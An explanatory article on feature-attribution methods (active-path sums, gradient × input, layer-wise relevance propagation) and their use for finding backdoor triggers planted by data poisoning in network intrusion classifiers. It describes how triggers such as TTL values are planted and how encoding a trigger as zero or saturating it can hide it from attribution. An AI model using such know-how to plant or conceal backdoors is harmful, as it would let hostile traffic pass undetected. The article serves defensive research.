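# Explaining a classifier's decisions through per-feature contributions, and using them to find backdoor triggers

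## Classifiers, contributions and planted triggers

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output among its input values, and each value's share is called its contribution. Analysts mostly use contributions to understand single decisions, but contributions may also help find backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. If the trigger decides the output, its contribution should stand out. Network intrusion detection, in which a model classifies traffic as harmless or hostile, is a natural setting for this problem because an attacker benefits directly when hostile traffic is classified as harmless.

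### A classifier for network traffic

A two-class classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of two labels, here benign or malicious. It first computes a score s (also called the logit) from the features, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half and is the usual threshold. The classifier returns benign for scores above the threshold and malicious for scores below it. An operator who fears missed attacks more than false alarms can raise the threshold. A benign prediction is any case the classifier labels benign, whether or not the traffic was harmless.

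The classifier learns from labelled records. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, so whoever controls the labels controls what the model classifies as harmless. For the *AIT Netflow Data Set*, for example, the Austrian Institute of Technology built eight test networks, each resembling a small enterprise with a mail server, a file share, a firewall and so on, and simulated ordinary user behaviour on them for four to six days. At some point it launched a sequence of attacks, including network scans, password cracking and data theft, and scripts then labelled the resulting traffic. On a live network, nobody has such a record of which traffic is malicious. Good labelled traffic is scarce, so organisations may have to train on data published by strangers.

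The records in that data set are in NetFlow, a format from the equipment maker Cisco that summarizes traffic. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point, such as a router, during some time interval and have certain properties in common. The flow record contains the set's source and destination addresses, port numbers, packet and byte counts, and timestamps. One of Claise's sample records describes a flow of 5,009 packets and 5,344,385 bytes, and another describes a flow of 5 packets and 6,534 bytes. A classifier for NetFlow data therefore takes a row of these values as input, without the content of any message.

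Every internet packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sending machine sets it, each router on the way subtracts one, and a router that brings it to zero discards the packet. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) lists common starting values of 64 on Linux and Mac machines, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network hardware. Since a flow contains many packets, its record keeps only the lowest and highest TTL among them. IANA's *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Entities*, the official register of fields for NetFlow's successor format, defines these as the minimum and maximum TTL, and data sets often abbreviate them to TTL_min and TTL_max. The sender can choose any starting value, so an attacker who knows how many routers are on the route can make packets arrive with almost any TTL.

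### Contributions in linear and nonlinear models

In a linear model the contribution of a feature follows directly from the formula. The score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The contribution of feature j is its weight times its value, wⱼxⱼ. For example, a classifier might have three features, each scaled so that its average over the training data is 0, and a constant b of 2.0.

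| Feature | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets in the flow | 3.0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Duration | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| TTL_max | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The contributions and the constant add up to a score of −2.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 6% that the flow is benign, so the classifier labels it malicious. The large packet count accounts for nearly all of the negative evidence. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between this record's score and the score of an all-zero record, a property called completeness. Resetting TTL_max to 0 would lower the score by exactly 0.2, whatever the values of the other two features.

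Nonlinear models violate that last condition. For example, a neural network unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but 0 if either input drops to 0. Measured by removal, each input contributes 1, so the contributions add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. One could instead give each input half the credit, or give all of it to whichever input changes from 0 to 1 second. The function itself doesn't determine which split to use, so an attribution method is a rule for choosing one.

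Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort existing attribution rules by the choices behind them, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare against, and which quantity to conserve when working back through the network. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. A feature's contribution in a neural network therefore always depends on the method used to calculate it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

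### One prediction, a whole data set, and the world outside

Contributions of this kind are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model treats a feature across a whole data set, for example by ranking all features by importance. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl et al., 2019) used global explanations to look for backdoors. One of its tools was the partial dependence plot, which fixes a feature at a given value in every record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this along the feature's range. This can create records that would rarely occur, because real features depend on one another. A second tool, the accumulated local effects plot, avoids much of this problem by averaging the model's slope only over records that have the given value. The analyst then searches either plot for a region where the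 model behaves counterintuitively.

Ranking features by average importance can hide a trigger that appears in only a few records. Suppose a feature contributes +8 to the score in one record out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is 0.08, which would put it below TTL_max in the table above. A local explanation of that one record still shows the +8, and an analyst can group local explanations afterwards to see whether many cases share the same odd pattern.

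Contributions are also easy to overinterpret. A contribution is the share of the classifier's score assigned to a feature. Sarpong and Commey distinguish it from a causal effect, which is how much the prediction would change if someone set the feature to a different value; most attribution methods measure that only under assumptions that users rarely state and data rarely satisfy. Even a true causal effect on the prediction describes only the model, not what makes traffic hostile. For example, a TTL of 128 is harmless, but if all the attacking machines in a data set ran Windows and all the others ran Linux, TTL would predict the label very well and a classifier would rely on it. TTL's contribution would then be large, and it would correctly describe the model.

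Researchers look for such leaks, a form of spurious correlation, even when they have no attacker in mind. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* includes an audit that fits a one-threshold rule to each feature separately. If the rule reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.90 on held-out data, the study scrutinizes the feature. The study removed TTL and other features to see how the model performed without them, and it used performance on a data set other than the original to test whether a feature had leaked the label.

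### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

A backdoored model must behave normally on clean inputs, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, and return the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, measures the first by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on unaltered data, and the second by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that set off the backdoor. In intrusion detection, the attacker's chosen output is "benign", and the success rate that matters is the one on malicious traffic, since harmless traffic would usually pass even without the trigger.

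An attacker can plant a backdoor in several ways, such as editing a finished model's weights, but the most common concern is data poisoning. Here the attacker inserts the trigger into M of the N training records, and the poisoning rate is M/N. A rate of 1% in a data set of a million flows means ten thousand altered records. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* that an attacker could plausibly upload a poisoned data set to a public platform such as Kaggle or Zenodo and wait for a victim to train on it, or bribe a data-labelling company.

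Triggers differ in how they alter a record. A replacement trigger overwrites a feature with a fixed value. For example, the model might return "benign" whenever the port number is a certain number, regardless of the other features. An addition trigger adds something to the original value. Høyheim and colleagues give the example of a sine wave added to a flow's bitrate, so that the triggered values still rise and fall with the underlying traffic. Abad and colleagues also distinguish static triggers, which are identical in every record, from dynamic ones, which the attacker tailors to each input.

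Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a corrupted-label attack (or dirty-label attack), the attacker puts the trigger into malicious records and flips their labels to benign. A careful reviewer of the training data might notice blatant attacks marked as harmless. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label as it was. Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, study a clean-label attack on a model that keeps learning after deployment and rehearses stored examples of older traffic. The trigger is a pattern in the time gaps between packets, which the attacker can produce in live traffic just by pacing the transmission. After the model has rehearsed the poisoned examples often enough, it associates the timing pattern with the benign class. Ariffin et al. contrast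 this with plain label flipping, in which the attacker uses no trigger and only wants to make the model worse overall. According to Abad and colleagues, the great majority of published defences have been tested only against dirty-label attacks.

### Why a trigger should dominate

A trigger must outweigh all the other evidence of an attack in the record. Suppose TTL_max is the trigger feature in the invented classifier above. The constant and the other two contributions sum to 2.0 − 4.5 − 0.5 = −3.0, so the flow is classified as benign only if TTL_max contributes more than 3.0, fifteen times its original 0.2. For a more conspicuous attack, the constant and the other contributions might sum to −7, and a single trigger that works for both attacks would have to contribute more than 7. A replacement trigger sets the feature to the same value in every triggered record, so its contribution in a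 linear model is always the same, while the contributions of packet counts and durations vary with the traffic.

A backdoor like this would soon be noticed in a linear model, because a weight that large would also shift the scores of ordinary records whenever their TTL varied a little. A neural network's output, by contrast, can be nearly insensitive to TTL over the normal range and still change sharply at one unusual value.

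Høyheim and colleagues build on this reasoning. They report that backdoor triggers, at least in tabular data such as flow records, show up as abnormally strong paths through the network, where a path is a chain of weights from a feature to the output. They expect the trigger feature to contribute about equally in all triggered cases, while the contributions of other features vary more. An analyst could therefore search the benign predictions for a group in which one feature accounts for the prediction, with nearly the same large contribution each time. Høyheim and colleagues tried this on an intrusion detector in which they had planted a TTL trigger.

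The idea rests on several assumptions. The analyst needs access to the inside of the model, because tracing weights or computing slopes takes more than submitting inputs and reading labels. The data at hand must contain enough triggered cases to form a group, though they need not be the data on which the model trained. The trigger must also sit in few features. If the example's 7 points were spread evenly over fifty features, each would contribute only 0.14, less than TTL_max contributed before anyone tampered with it. For the contributions to be uniform, the trigger must be static and should preferably replace a feature's value, since a trigger that adds to the value leaves the traffic's original variation in place. Flipped labels force the model during training to rank the trigger above evidence of malice, while clean-label poisoning applies no such direct pressure, although a successful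 trigger must still override that evidence somehow. Finally, the argument assumes that the trigger wins by making a large contribution toward the benign class, but a nonlinear network could also learn to switch off the units that carry the evidence of malice, and then the trigger would not need a large contribution of its own.

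## Adding up the active paths of a ReLU network

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which makes them linear within small regions of their input space. Inside such a region, a feature's contribution is as easy to calculate as in a linear model. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies max(0, z) to the result z. If z is positive, the unit is on and passes z along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

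For any single record, every unit is either on or off. An analyst who knows which units are on can delete the others. The rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so its score is a linear formula:

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The numbers β₁ to βₙ are the slope coefficients, and β₀ is the intercept. They act as the weights and constant of a linear model, but they may change from one record to the next because different records activate different units.

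Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate the contributions from active paths. For a given record, a path from a feature to the output is active if all the hidden units along it are on. The product of the weights along an active path is the amount the score rises through that path when the feature rises by 1. The slope coefficient βⱼ is the sum of these products over all active paths that start at feature j. Chains that carry only a bias do not count as active paths, partly because the method is about features and partly because a single constant, β₀, can stand in for all the biases together.

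The method comes from work on Bayesian neural networks, which store a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The slope coefficients of such a network have credible intervals, but the formula also holds for ordinary ReLU networks.

### A worked network

Consider a classifier with three features: a flow's duration d and byte count b, both scaled to start at 0, and a feature t that an attacker uses as a trigger. It has two hidden units:

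h₁ = ReLU(3t + d − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(d + 2b)

s = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

Without the trigger, an attack flow with d = 1 and b = 1 has t = 0. The sum inside h₁ is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, so h₁ is off. The sum inside h₂ is 1 + 2 = 3. The score is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, so the classifier labels the flow malicious. If the attacker sets t to 1, the sum inside h₁ becomes 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and h₂ stays at 3. The score is then 4 − 3 + 1 = +2, so the classifier labels the flow benign.

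| Path | Product of weights | Without trigger (0, 1, 1) | With trigger (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t → h₁ → score | 3 × 2 = 6 | off | +6 |
| d → h₁ → score | 1 × 2 = 2 | off | +2 |
| d → h₂ → score | 1 × (−1) = −1 | −1 | −1 |
| b → h₂ → score | 2 × (−1) = −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Intercept | | +1 | −3 |
| Score | | −2 | +2 |

In the triggered record, t contributes 6, d contributes 2 − 1 = 1 and b contributes −2. Adding the intercept of −3 gives the score of +2. The path from t through h₁ makes the largest contribution, and it was inactive until the attacker set the trigger.

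The attacker altered only t, but the contribution of d and the intercept also changed. Because d also feeds into h₁, switching that unit on opened a second path for d and changed its contribution from −1 to +1. The bias of −2 inside h₁ also reached the output, multiplied by 2, which moved the intercept from +1 to −3. The score rose by 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, so t's contribution of 6 overstates the trigger's effect.

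In this network, h₁ is on for every record with t = 1 because d is never negative, so the trigger always contributes exactly 6. An analyst would look for this uniformity. In a deeper network, other features can switch units along the trigger's paths on and off, so its contribution would be only roughly constant.

### From paths to gradients

The same method works for any number of layers. In their proof, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues give every hidden unit one slope per feature and one constant. For a first-layer unit that is on, these are its weights and its bias. For a later unit that is on, the slope for feature j is the weighted sum of the feature-j slopes of the units that feed into it, and the constant is its own bias plus the weighted sum of their constants. If a unit is off, its slopes and constant are all zero. The output has no ReLU, so the same sums give its slopes, β₁ to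 βₙ, and its constant, β₀.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that if no unit's z is exactly 0 at a record, the score equals β₀ + Σβⱼxⱼ exactly within a small ball around that record. A small enough change to the input doesn't change the sign of any z, so the same units stay on and the formula stays the same. If some z is 0, the record lies on the boundary between two regions, and the slightest change can switch that unit. Inside the ball, a two-class network with a sigmoid output is a logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes.

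The ball's radius is the distance to the closest boundary. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) calculate this distance with a formula from earlier work, which divides the absolute value of each unit's z by the length of z's gradient and takes the smallest result. For the untriggered record above, this gives 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 for h₁ and 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 for h₂, so the radius is 0.32. For the triggered record, the radius is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. Removing the trigger changes t by 1, which is well outside either ball. A network with thousands of units may have boundaries much closer to each record.

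The slope coefficients are the gradient of the score with respect to the features (Corollary 1), which follows from differentiating the linear formula. This makes the method practical. A network with three hidden layers of 50 units each has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible paths from each feature to the output, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, adds them up in a single pass without listing them.

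*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general version of the same sum. The derivative of a network's output with respect to a feature is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output. Each path's term is the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so in a ReLU network only the active paths remain.

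The contribution of feature j is then φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ, its slope coefficient times its value. Other authors call this gradient × input, and in a ReLU network the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation yields the same numbers. Ancona and colleagues use two investments to illustrate why the slope alone is not enough. Suppose each dollar in the first returns $1.05 after ten years and each dollar in the second returns $10. The second has the larger slope, so an extra dollar should go there. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Similarly, explaining why a flow got its score requires the contributions, not just the slopes.

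### The intercept belongs to no feature

The contributions add up to the score minus the intercept β₀. In the triggered record they sum to 5, while the score is 2. An all-zero record scores 1, so the contributions also do not sum to the difference between the two records' scores, which is 1. Gradient × input therefore lacks completeness unless the network has no biases, in which case β₀ is 0 and the contributions sum to the score.

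In their paper on intrusion detection, Høyheim and colleagues write the score as Σβⱼxⱼ with no intercept, although their units have biases. For the worked network, that equation would give 5 instead of 2. Omitting the intercept doesn't change the individual contributions, but it leaves the explanation incomplete, because the intercept depends on which units a record switches on.

How much the intercept matters depends on how nonlinear the model is. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on artificial data where the label depended only on the sum of two features. The slope coefficients were the same for all three predictions they explained, so the network had learned a linear rule with a constant intercept. They then trained a network to predict the number of rings in an abalone's shell, which indicates its age, from body measurements. The coefficient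 for the weight of the meat differed among the three animals they examined. The intercept also made up more of the predictions than in the first network, which they attributed to the model's nonlinearity.

One alternative is to count each bias as part of its path. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines a path as a sequence of hidden units, one per layer, and gives each path a linear formula that includes the first unit's bias. The formula counts only if every unit on the path is on. In the worked network, the path through h₁ has the formula 2(3t + d − 2). In the triggered record this equals 4, which is exactly how much the trigger raised the score. The path through h₂ adds −3, and the output's own bias adds 1. The 4 measures the trigger's effect better than t's contribution of 6 does, but it belongs to t and d jointly, so it does not identify which of them is the trigger.

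### The zero point

A feature with the value 0 always has a contribution of 0, whatever it does to the score. To see how this can hide a trigger, replace t in the worked network by u = 1 − t, so that the attacker's signal is now u = 0 and ordinary traffic has u = 1. The first unit becomes

h₁ = ReLU(−3u + d + 1)

and every score stays the same. In the triggered record the slope coefficient of u is −6, but its contribution is −6 × 0 = 0, and the intercept is +3. In the untriggered record h₁ is off, so the contribution of u is again 0. An analyst who looked only at contributions would find nothing unusual about u, even though it alone decides between a score of −2 and a score of +2.

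An input value of 0 often has no special meaning. Khakzar and colleagues point out that a black pixel, which has the value 0, does not necessarily mean that a feature is missing. The empty centre of a handwritten 0, for instance, is evidence that the digit is a 0. If the pixels there have the value 0, gradient × input gives them no credit for that evidence.

Where zero lies is usually a by-product of how someone prepared the data. Multiplying a feature by a constant does no harm, because the slope coefficient shrinks in proportion. Shifting it does change the contribution. Suppose t is a rescaled time-to-live value, t = (TTL_max − 64)/2, so that 64 becomes 0 and 66 becomes 1. A network that reads TTL_max directly could compute the same scores with

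h₁ = ReLU(1.5 × TTL_max + d − 98)

In the triggered record, TTL_max would have a slope coefficient of 3 and contribute 3 × 66 = 198, and the intercept would be −195. The score is still 198 + 1 − 2 − 195 = 2. In an ordinary flow with TTL_max at 64 and a duration long enough to switch on h₁, TTL_max would contribute 192, so the trigger would hardly stand out.

Common ways of scaling data put zero in different places. Subtracting the average puts zero at the average value, so a contribution measures how far the feature departs from an ordinary record. Scaling to the range from 0 to 1, which Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues did with a breast cancer data set, puts zero at the lowest value. A trigger that used the lowest value would therefore have no contribution. Some attribution methods measure against an explicit reference input instead of relying on where the scaling puts zero.

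### Across a region boundary

The linear formula holds within one region, and a trigger usually works by moving a record into another. In the untriggered record the coefficient of t is 0, so the formula predicts that changing t has no effect, but the score starts to rise once t passes 1/3 and reaches the benign side when t reaches 2/3. An analyst with only untriggered records would see a contribution of 0 for t in every record.

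Starting from the triggered record, the formula predicts that resetting t to 0 will lower the score by 6, but the score drops by 4. Resetting d alone lowers the score by 1, and resetting b alone raises it by 2. Both changes match the features' contributions because neither reset switches a unit off. Resetting t and d together lowers the score by 3, although their contributions sum to 7.

No other way of splitting the credit would fix all of these mismatches, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. Ancona and colleagues compared five attribution methods, including gradient × input and removing one feature at a time. They proved that these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

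A trigger can also have a contribution of 0 at a value other than zero. Take this network, which reads only t:

s = 4 × ReLU(3t) − 4 × ReLU(3t − 1) − 2

It scores −2 at t = 0 and +2 at t = 1, like the worked network. Once t exceeds 1/3, both units are on, and their paths have weight products of +12 and −12. The slope coefficient is therefore 0, and the entire score of +2 comes from the intercept. Engineers call this saturation, because the trigger has already had its full effect and raising t further doesn't change the score. The two strong paths cancel in the sum, but an analyst could still find them by looking at each path separately.

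Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues call their local explanations exact, which is true in the narrow sense that the coefficients come straight from the network's weights and reproduce its score. They contrast these explanations with LIME, a popular method that samples inputs near a record and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. They prove that LIME's coefficients converge to the same β if all its samples lie within the ball. With more widely spread samples, LIME blends several regions, and its coefficients generally differ from β. Those wider samples can still make LIME more useful for finding a trigger. Around the untriggered record, they would include some with t above 1/3, so LIME could pick up an effect of t that the exact coefficient misses.

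An exact formula also does not determine how to divide the credit. The trigger's contribution was 6, 0 or 198 depending only on how the data encoded it, and the linear formula was exact in each case.

### Leaky and smooth activations

The linear formula also works with other activation functions made of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU, for example, leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small number such as 0.1. The network still divides the input space into regions, and Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues note that Proposition 1 extends to any continuous activation function of this kind.

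In a leaky ReLU network, no path is ever fully off. If the example network used leaky ReLU with a factor of 0.1, h₁ in the untriggered record would be −0.1 instead of 0. The path from t would have a product of 3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, and the score would be −2.2. The trigger would raise that path's product from 0.6 to 6. Because paths would differ only in strength, an analyst would have to choose a threshold before listing the ones the trigger activates.

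Smooth functions such as the sigmoid break the formula altogether. The score is curved everywhere, so the gradient describes only a tangent, which generally departs from the true score as soon as the input moves. Saturation also becomes routine. Take the score

s = 8 × sigmoid(20t − 10) − 4

The score is almost exactly −4 at t = 0 and +4 at t = 1. The curve is nearly flat at t = 1, so the gradient and the contribution of t are both about 0.007 there. The trigger raises the score by 8, but its contribution is less than a thousandth of that. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues used sigmoid hidden units in their main experiments and trained separate ReLU networks for the local explanations.

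Høyheim and colleagues also define active paths only for fully connected layers, so they lose the explanations when they add transformer layers or convolutional layers, which scan an image with a small set of shared weights. A convolution only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and Ancona and colleagues state that their sum over paths holds for it. Høyheim and colleagues also think an extension to convolutional networks is feasible. A transformer, however, multiplies activations by one another, so its score would not be linear even if an analyst fixed the state of every unit.

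### Selecting the critical paths

Adding up all active paths treats weak paths the same as strong ones, and several researchers have tried to isolate the few that matter. Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for a small set of units that would reproduce the network's output for a given image with the rest of the network switched off. Khakzar and colleagues re-examined this work.

Khakzar and colleagues showed that such a search can go wrong because switching off an active unit changes the inputs to later units, and some that were off for the original image may turn on. The remaining units can then produce the right output through a path that the network never used. They wrote an algorithm that deliberately looks for such paths and ran it on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, with 1,000 images. When the algorithm kept 10% of the units, about 69% of those had been off in the original network.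 The share was about 8% with Wang and colleagues' method under the original settings.

Their own method keeps the units that contribute most to the output. It estimates each unit's contribution as its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, so a unit that is off contributes 0 and is never selected. It then freezes all other units at their original values and computes the gradient through the selected units only. Freezing leaves the on-off pattern intact, so the resulting sub-network is still linear near the input.

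This selection improved the explanations considerably. In one test, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the pixels with the highest contributions from every image, retrained the network and checked whether its accuracy fell. If it did not, the deleted pixels could not have been essential. On two image data sets, plain gradient × input did badly because the pixels it ranked highest were not essential. Gradients through the selected units did much better. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that single pixels are too strongly correlated for their individual contributions to mean much, whereas a hidden unit responds to a group of pixels.

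For flow records, Høyheim and colleagues compute contributions from every active path. They select frequently used paths only later, when they try to remove a backdoor. Because a flow record has far fewer features than an image has pixels, the failure on images may not occur here, but some flow features are closely related. For example, TTL_min and TTL_max are equal whenever all packets of a flow arrive with the same TTL, and a network can then split its reliance between the two in many ways without changing any score.

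## Passing relevance back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes contributions by passing the score back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, mainly to find out which pixels an image classifier relies on. LRP assigns the whole score to the output unit, then divides it among the units that feed into that unit. It divides each unit's share, which Bach and colleagues call relevance, in the same way until it reaches the features. In their heatmaps of aeroplane photographs, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, a spurious correlation that other researchers had already suspected.

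In a ReLU network, the simplest version of LRP gives the same contributions as the sum over active paths. Unlike that sum, LRP lets the analyst change how a unit divides its relevance. This helps with images, where gradient × input does badly, and with transformers, where the linear formula no longer holds.

### The basic rule

Suppose unit i outputs aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. Unit j first computes

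zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + cⱼ

where cⱼ is its bias. Under the basic rule, unit i's share of unit j's relevance Rⱼ is proportional to what it added to zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The relevance Rᵢ is the sum of the shares that unit i receives from all units in the next layer. Without biases, the fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

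In the worked example, when the trigger is present and the input is (t, d, b) = (1, 1, 1), the hidden units output h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and the score is 2.

| Unit | Relevance | Terms in its sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | h₁: 4, h₂: −3, bias: 1 | h₁: 4, h₂: −3, bias: 1 |
| h₁ | 4 | t: 3, d: 1, bias: −2 | t: 6, d: 2, bias: −4 |
| h₂ | −3 | d: 1, b: 2 | d: −1, b: −2 |

The totals are 6 for t, 1 for d, −2 for b and −3 for the biases, exactly as with the active paths.

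Relevance is conserved only if the biases count as recipients. Bach and colleagues show that the inputs of unit j together receive Rⱼ × (1 − cⱼ/zⱼ). For h₁ the factor is 1 + 2/2 = 2, so t and d together receive 8, although h₁ has a relevance of only 4. The bias share of −4 makes up the difference. Bach and colleagues mention that one can instead spread the bias share over the inputs, which restores the sum but credits features with a constant that none of them caused.

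### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

Ancona and colleagues give a short proof and credit two earlier ones from 2016. The claim is that every unit's relevance equals its output times the gradient of the score with respect to that output:

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂s/∂aⱼ

This is true at the output unit, where aⱼ is the score itself and the gradient is 1. Now suppose that it is true for every unit j in some layer. Inserting it into the basic rule and adding up the shares gives, for a unit i one layer below,

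Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (aⱼ/zⱼ) × ∂s/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU unit, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ equals the slope of ReLU, whether the unit is on or off. The sum is then the chain rule for ∂s/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂s/∂aᵢ. Repeating the step down to the features gives xᵢ × ∂s/∂xᵢ, which is gradient × input.

With other activation functions, the ratio of output to input replaces the slope. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, Ancona and colleagues note that this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. This isn't true of the sigmoid, because its value at z = 0 is 0.5. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. In experiments with sigmoid networks, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated the contributions on a few features and failed to produce meaningful explanations. A trigger search would be vulnerable to this error because the analyst is looking for one dominant feature.

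### The ε, γ and z⁺ rules

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, which may be close to 0. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small positive number ε to the size of the divisor:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

In a ReLU network, the relevance of a barely active unit is proportional to its small output, which cancels the small divisor. The proof of equality with gradient × input ignores ε. If ε is not negligible, it multiplies each path's contribution by |z|/(|z| + ε) at every unit on the path, including the output. Paths through weakly activated units shrink the most, and the lost relevance is not assigned to any feature. In the worked network, setting ε to 1, far above the values used for numerical stability, lowers the trigger's contribution from 6 to 2.67.

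The γ rule favours positive weights. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe it as a way to reduce noise in the explanation. Writing w⁺ for max(0, w), the rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

The z⁺ rule goes further and drops every negative term:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ × Rⱼ

In this form, neither rule assigns relevance to the biases. In the worked network, h₁ is the only unit that adds to the score, so under the z⁺ rule it receives both points. It passes them to t and d in the ratio 3 to 1.

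| Rule | t | d | b | Biases and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| ε = 1 | 2.67 | 0.39 | −1 | −0.06 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| z⁺ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in score when the feature is reset to 0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | |

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a version of the z⁺ rule that also counts positive biases in the divisor. The output's bias then receives 0.4, which leaves 1.2 for t and 0.4 for d. The z⁺ rule belongs to a wider family of rules proposed by Bach and colleagues. These rules handle positive and negative terms separately and weight them by two constants, α and β, so the analyst can decide how much the evidence against a decision should count.

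Dropping the negative terms makes the trigger easy to see, since t receives three quarters of the relevance. But the byte count b, the strongest evidence of an attack in this record, disappears from the explanation. For the untriggered record the z⁺ rule fails because no unit adds to the score and the divisor is 0, so an analyst would have to explain −s instead.

All of these rules multiply by aᵢ, so a trigger that the data encodes as 0 still gets no relevance. The γ and z⁺ rules do give the full score of 2 to the saturated trigger, whose two strong paths cancelled. However, that network has only one feature, so any rule that gives the biases no share must assign all the relevance to that feature.

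### Conservation does not settle the answer

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints rather than a particular formula, and they say that different rules can satisfy them. For a linear classifier, for example, one could divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term, or give each feature its own term plus an equal share of the constant. Both rules conserve the score. The table applies them to the invented three-feature classifier from earlier, which had a constant of 2.0 and a score of −2.8.

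| Feature | Weight × value | Split by absolute size | Own term plus a third of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets in the flow | −4.5 | −2.42 | −3.83 |
| Duration | −0.5 | −0.27 | +0.17 |
| TTL_max | +0.2 | −0.11 | +0.87 |

Bach and colleagues reject the split by absolute size as unrealistic for many problems, because it gives every feature the same sign as the score. TTL_max would count as evidence of an attack although it raised the score. They find dividing up the constant more plausible, but this also has an odd effect here, because duration now appears to favour the benign class. They suggest further constraints, such as giving a larger share to an input with a larger positive term, but these still don't determine the exact amounts.

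The choice of rule therefore needs some other justification. One option is to test whether the explanations predict how the model behaves, which a heatmap's neat appearance cannot show. If the features with the most relevance drive the output, deleting them should change it quickly. Researchers call an explanation that passes such tests faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested explanations of VGG-16, a ReLU image network, on 3,800 images. They blurred 1,024 pixels at a time, once starting with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. Their own LRP software scored 1.77 and an established LRP package 1.69. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.50, the size of the plain gradient 0.73, and a random ranking about 0.

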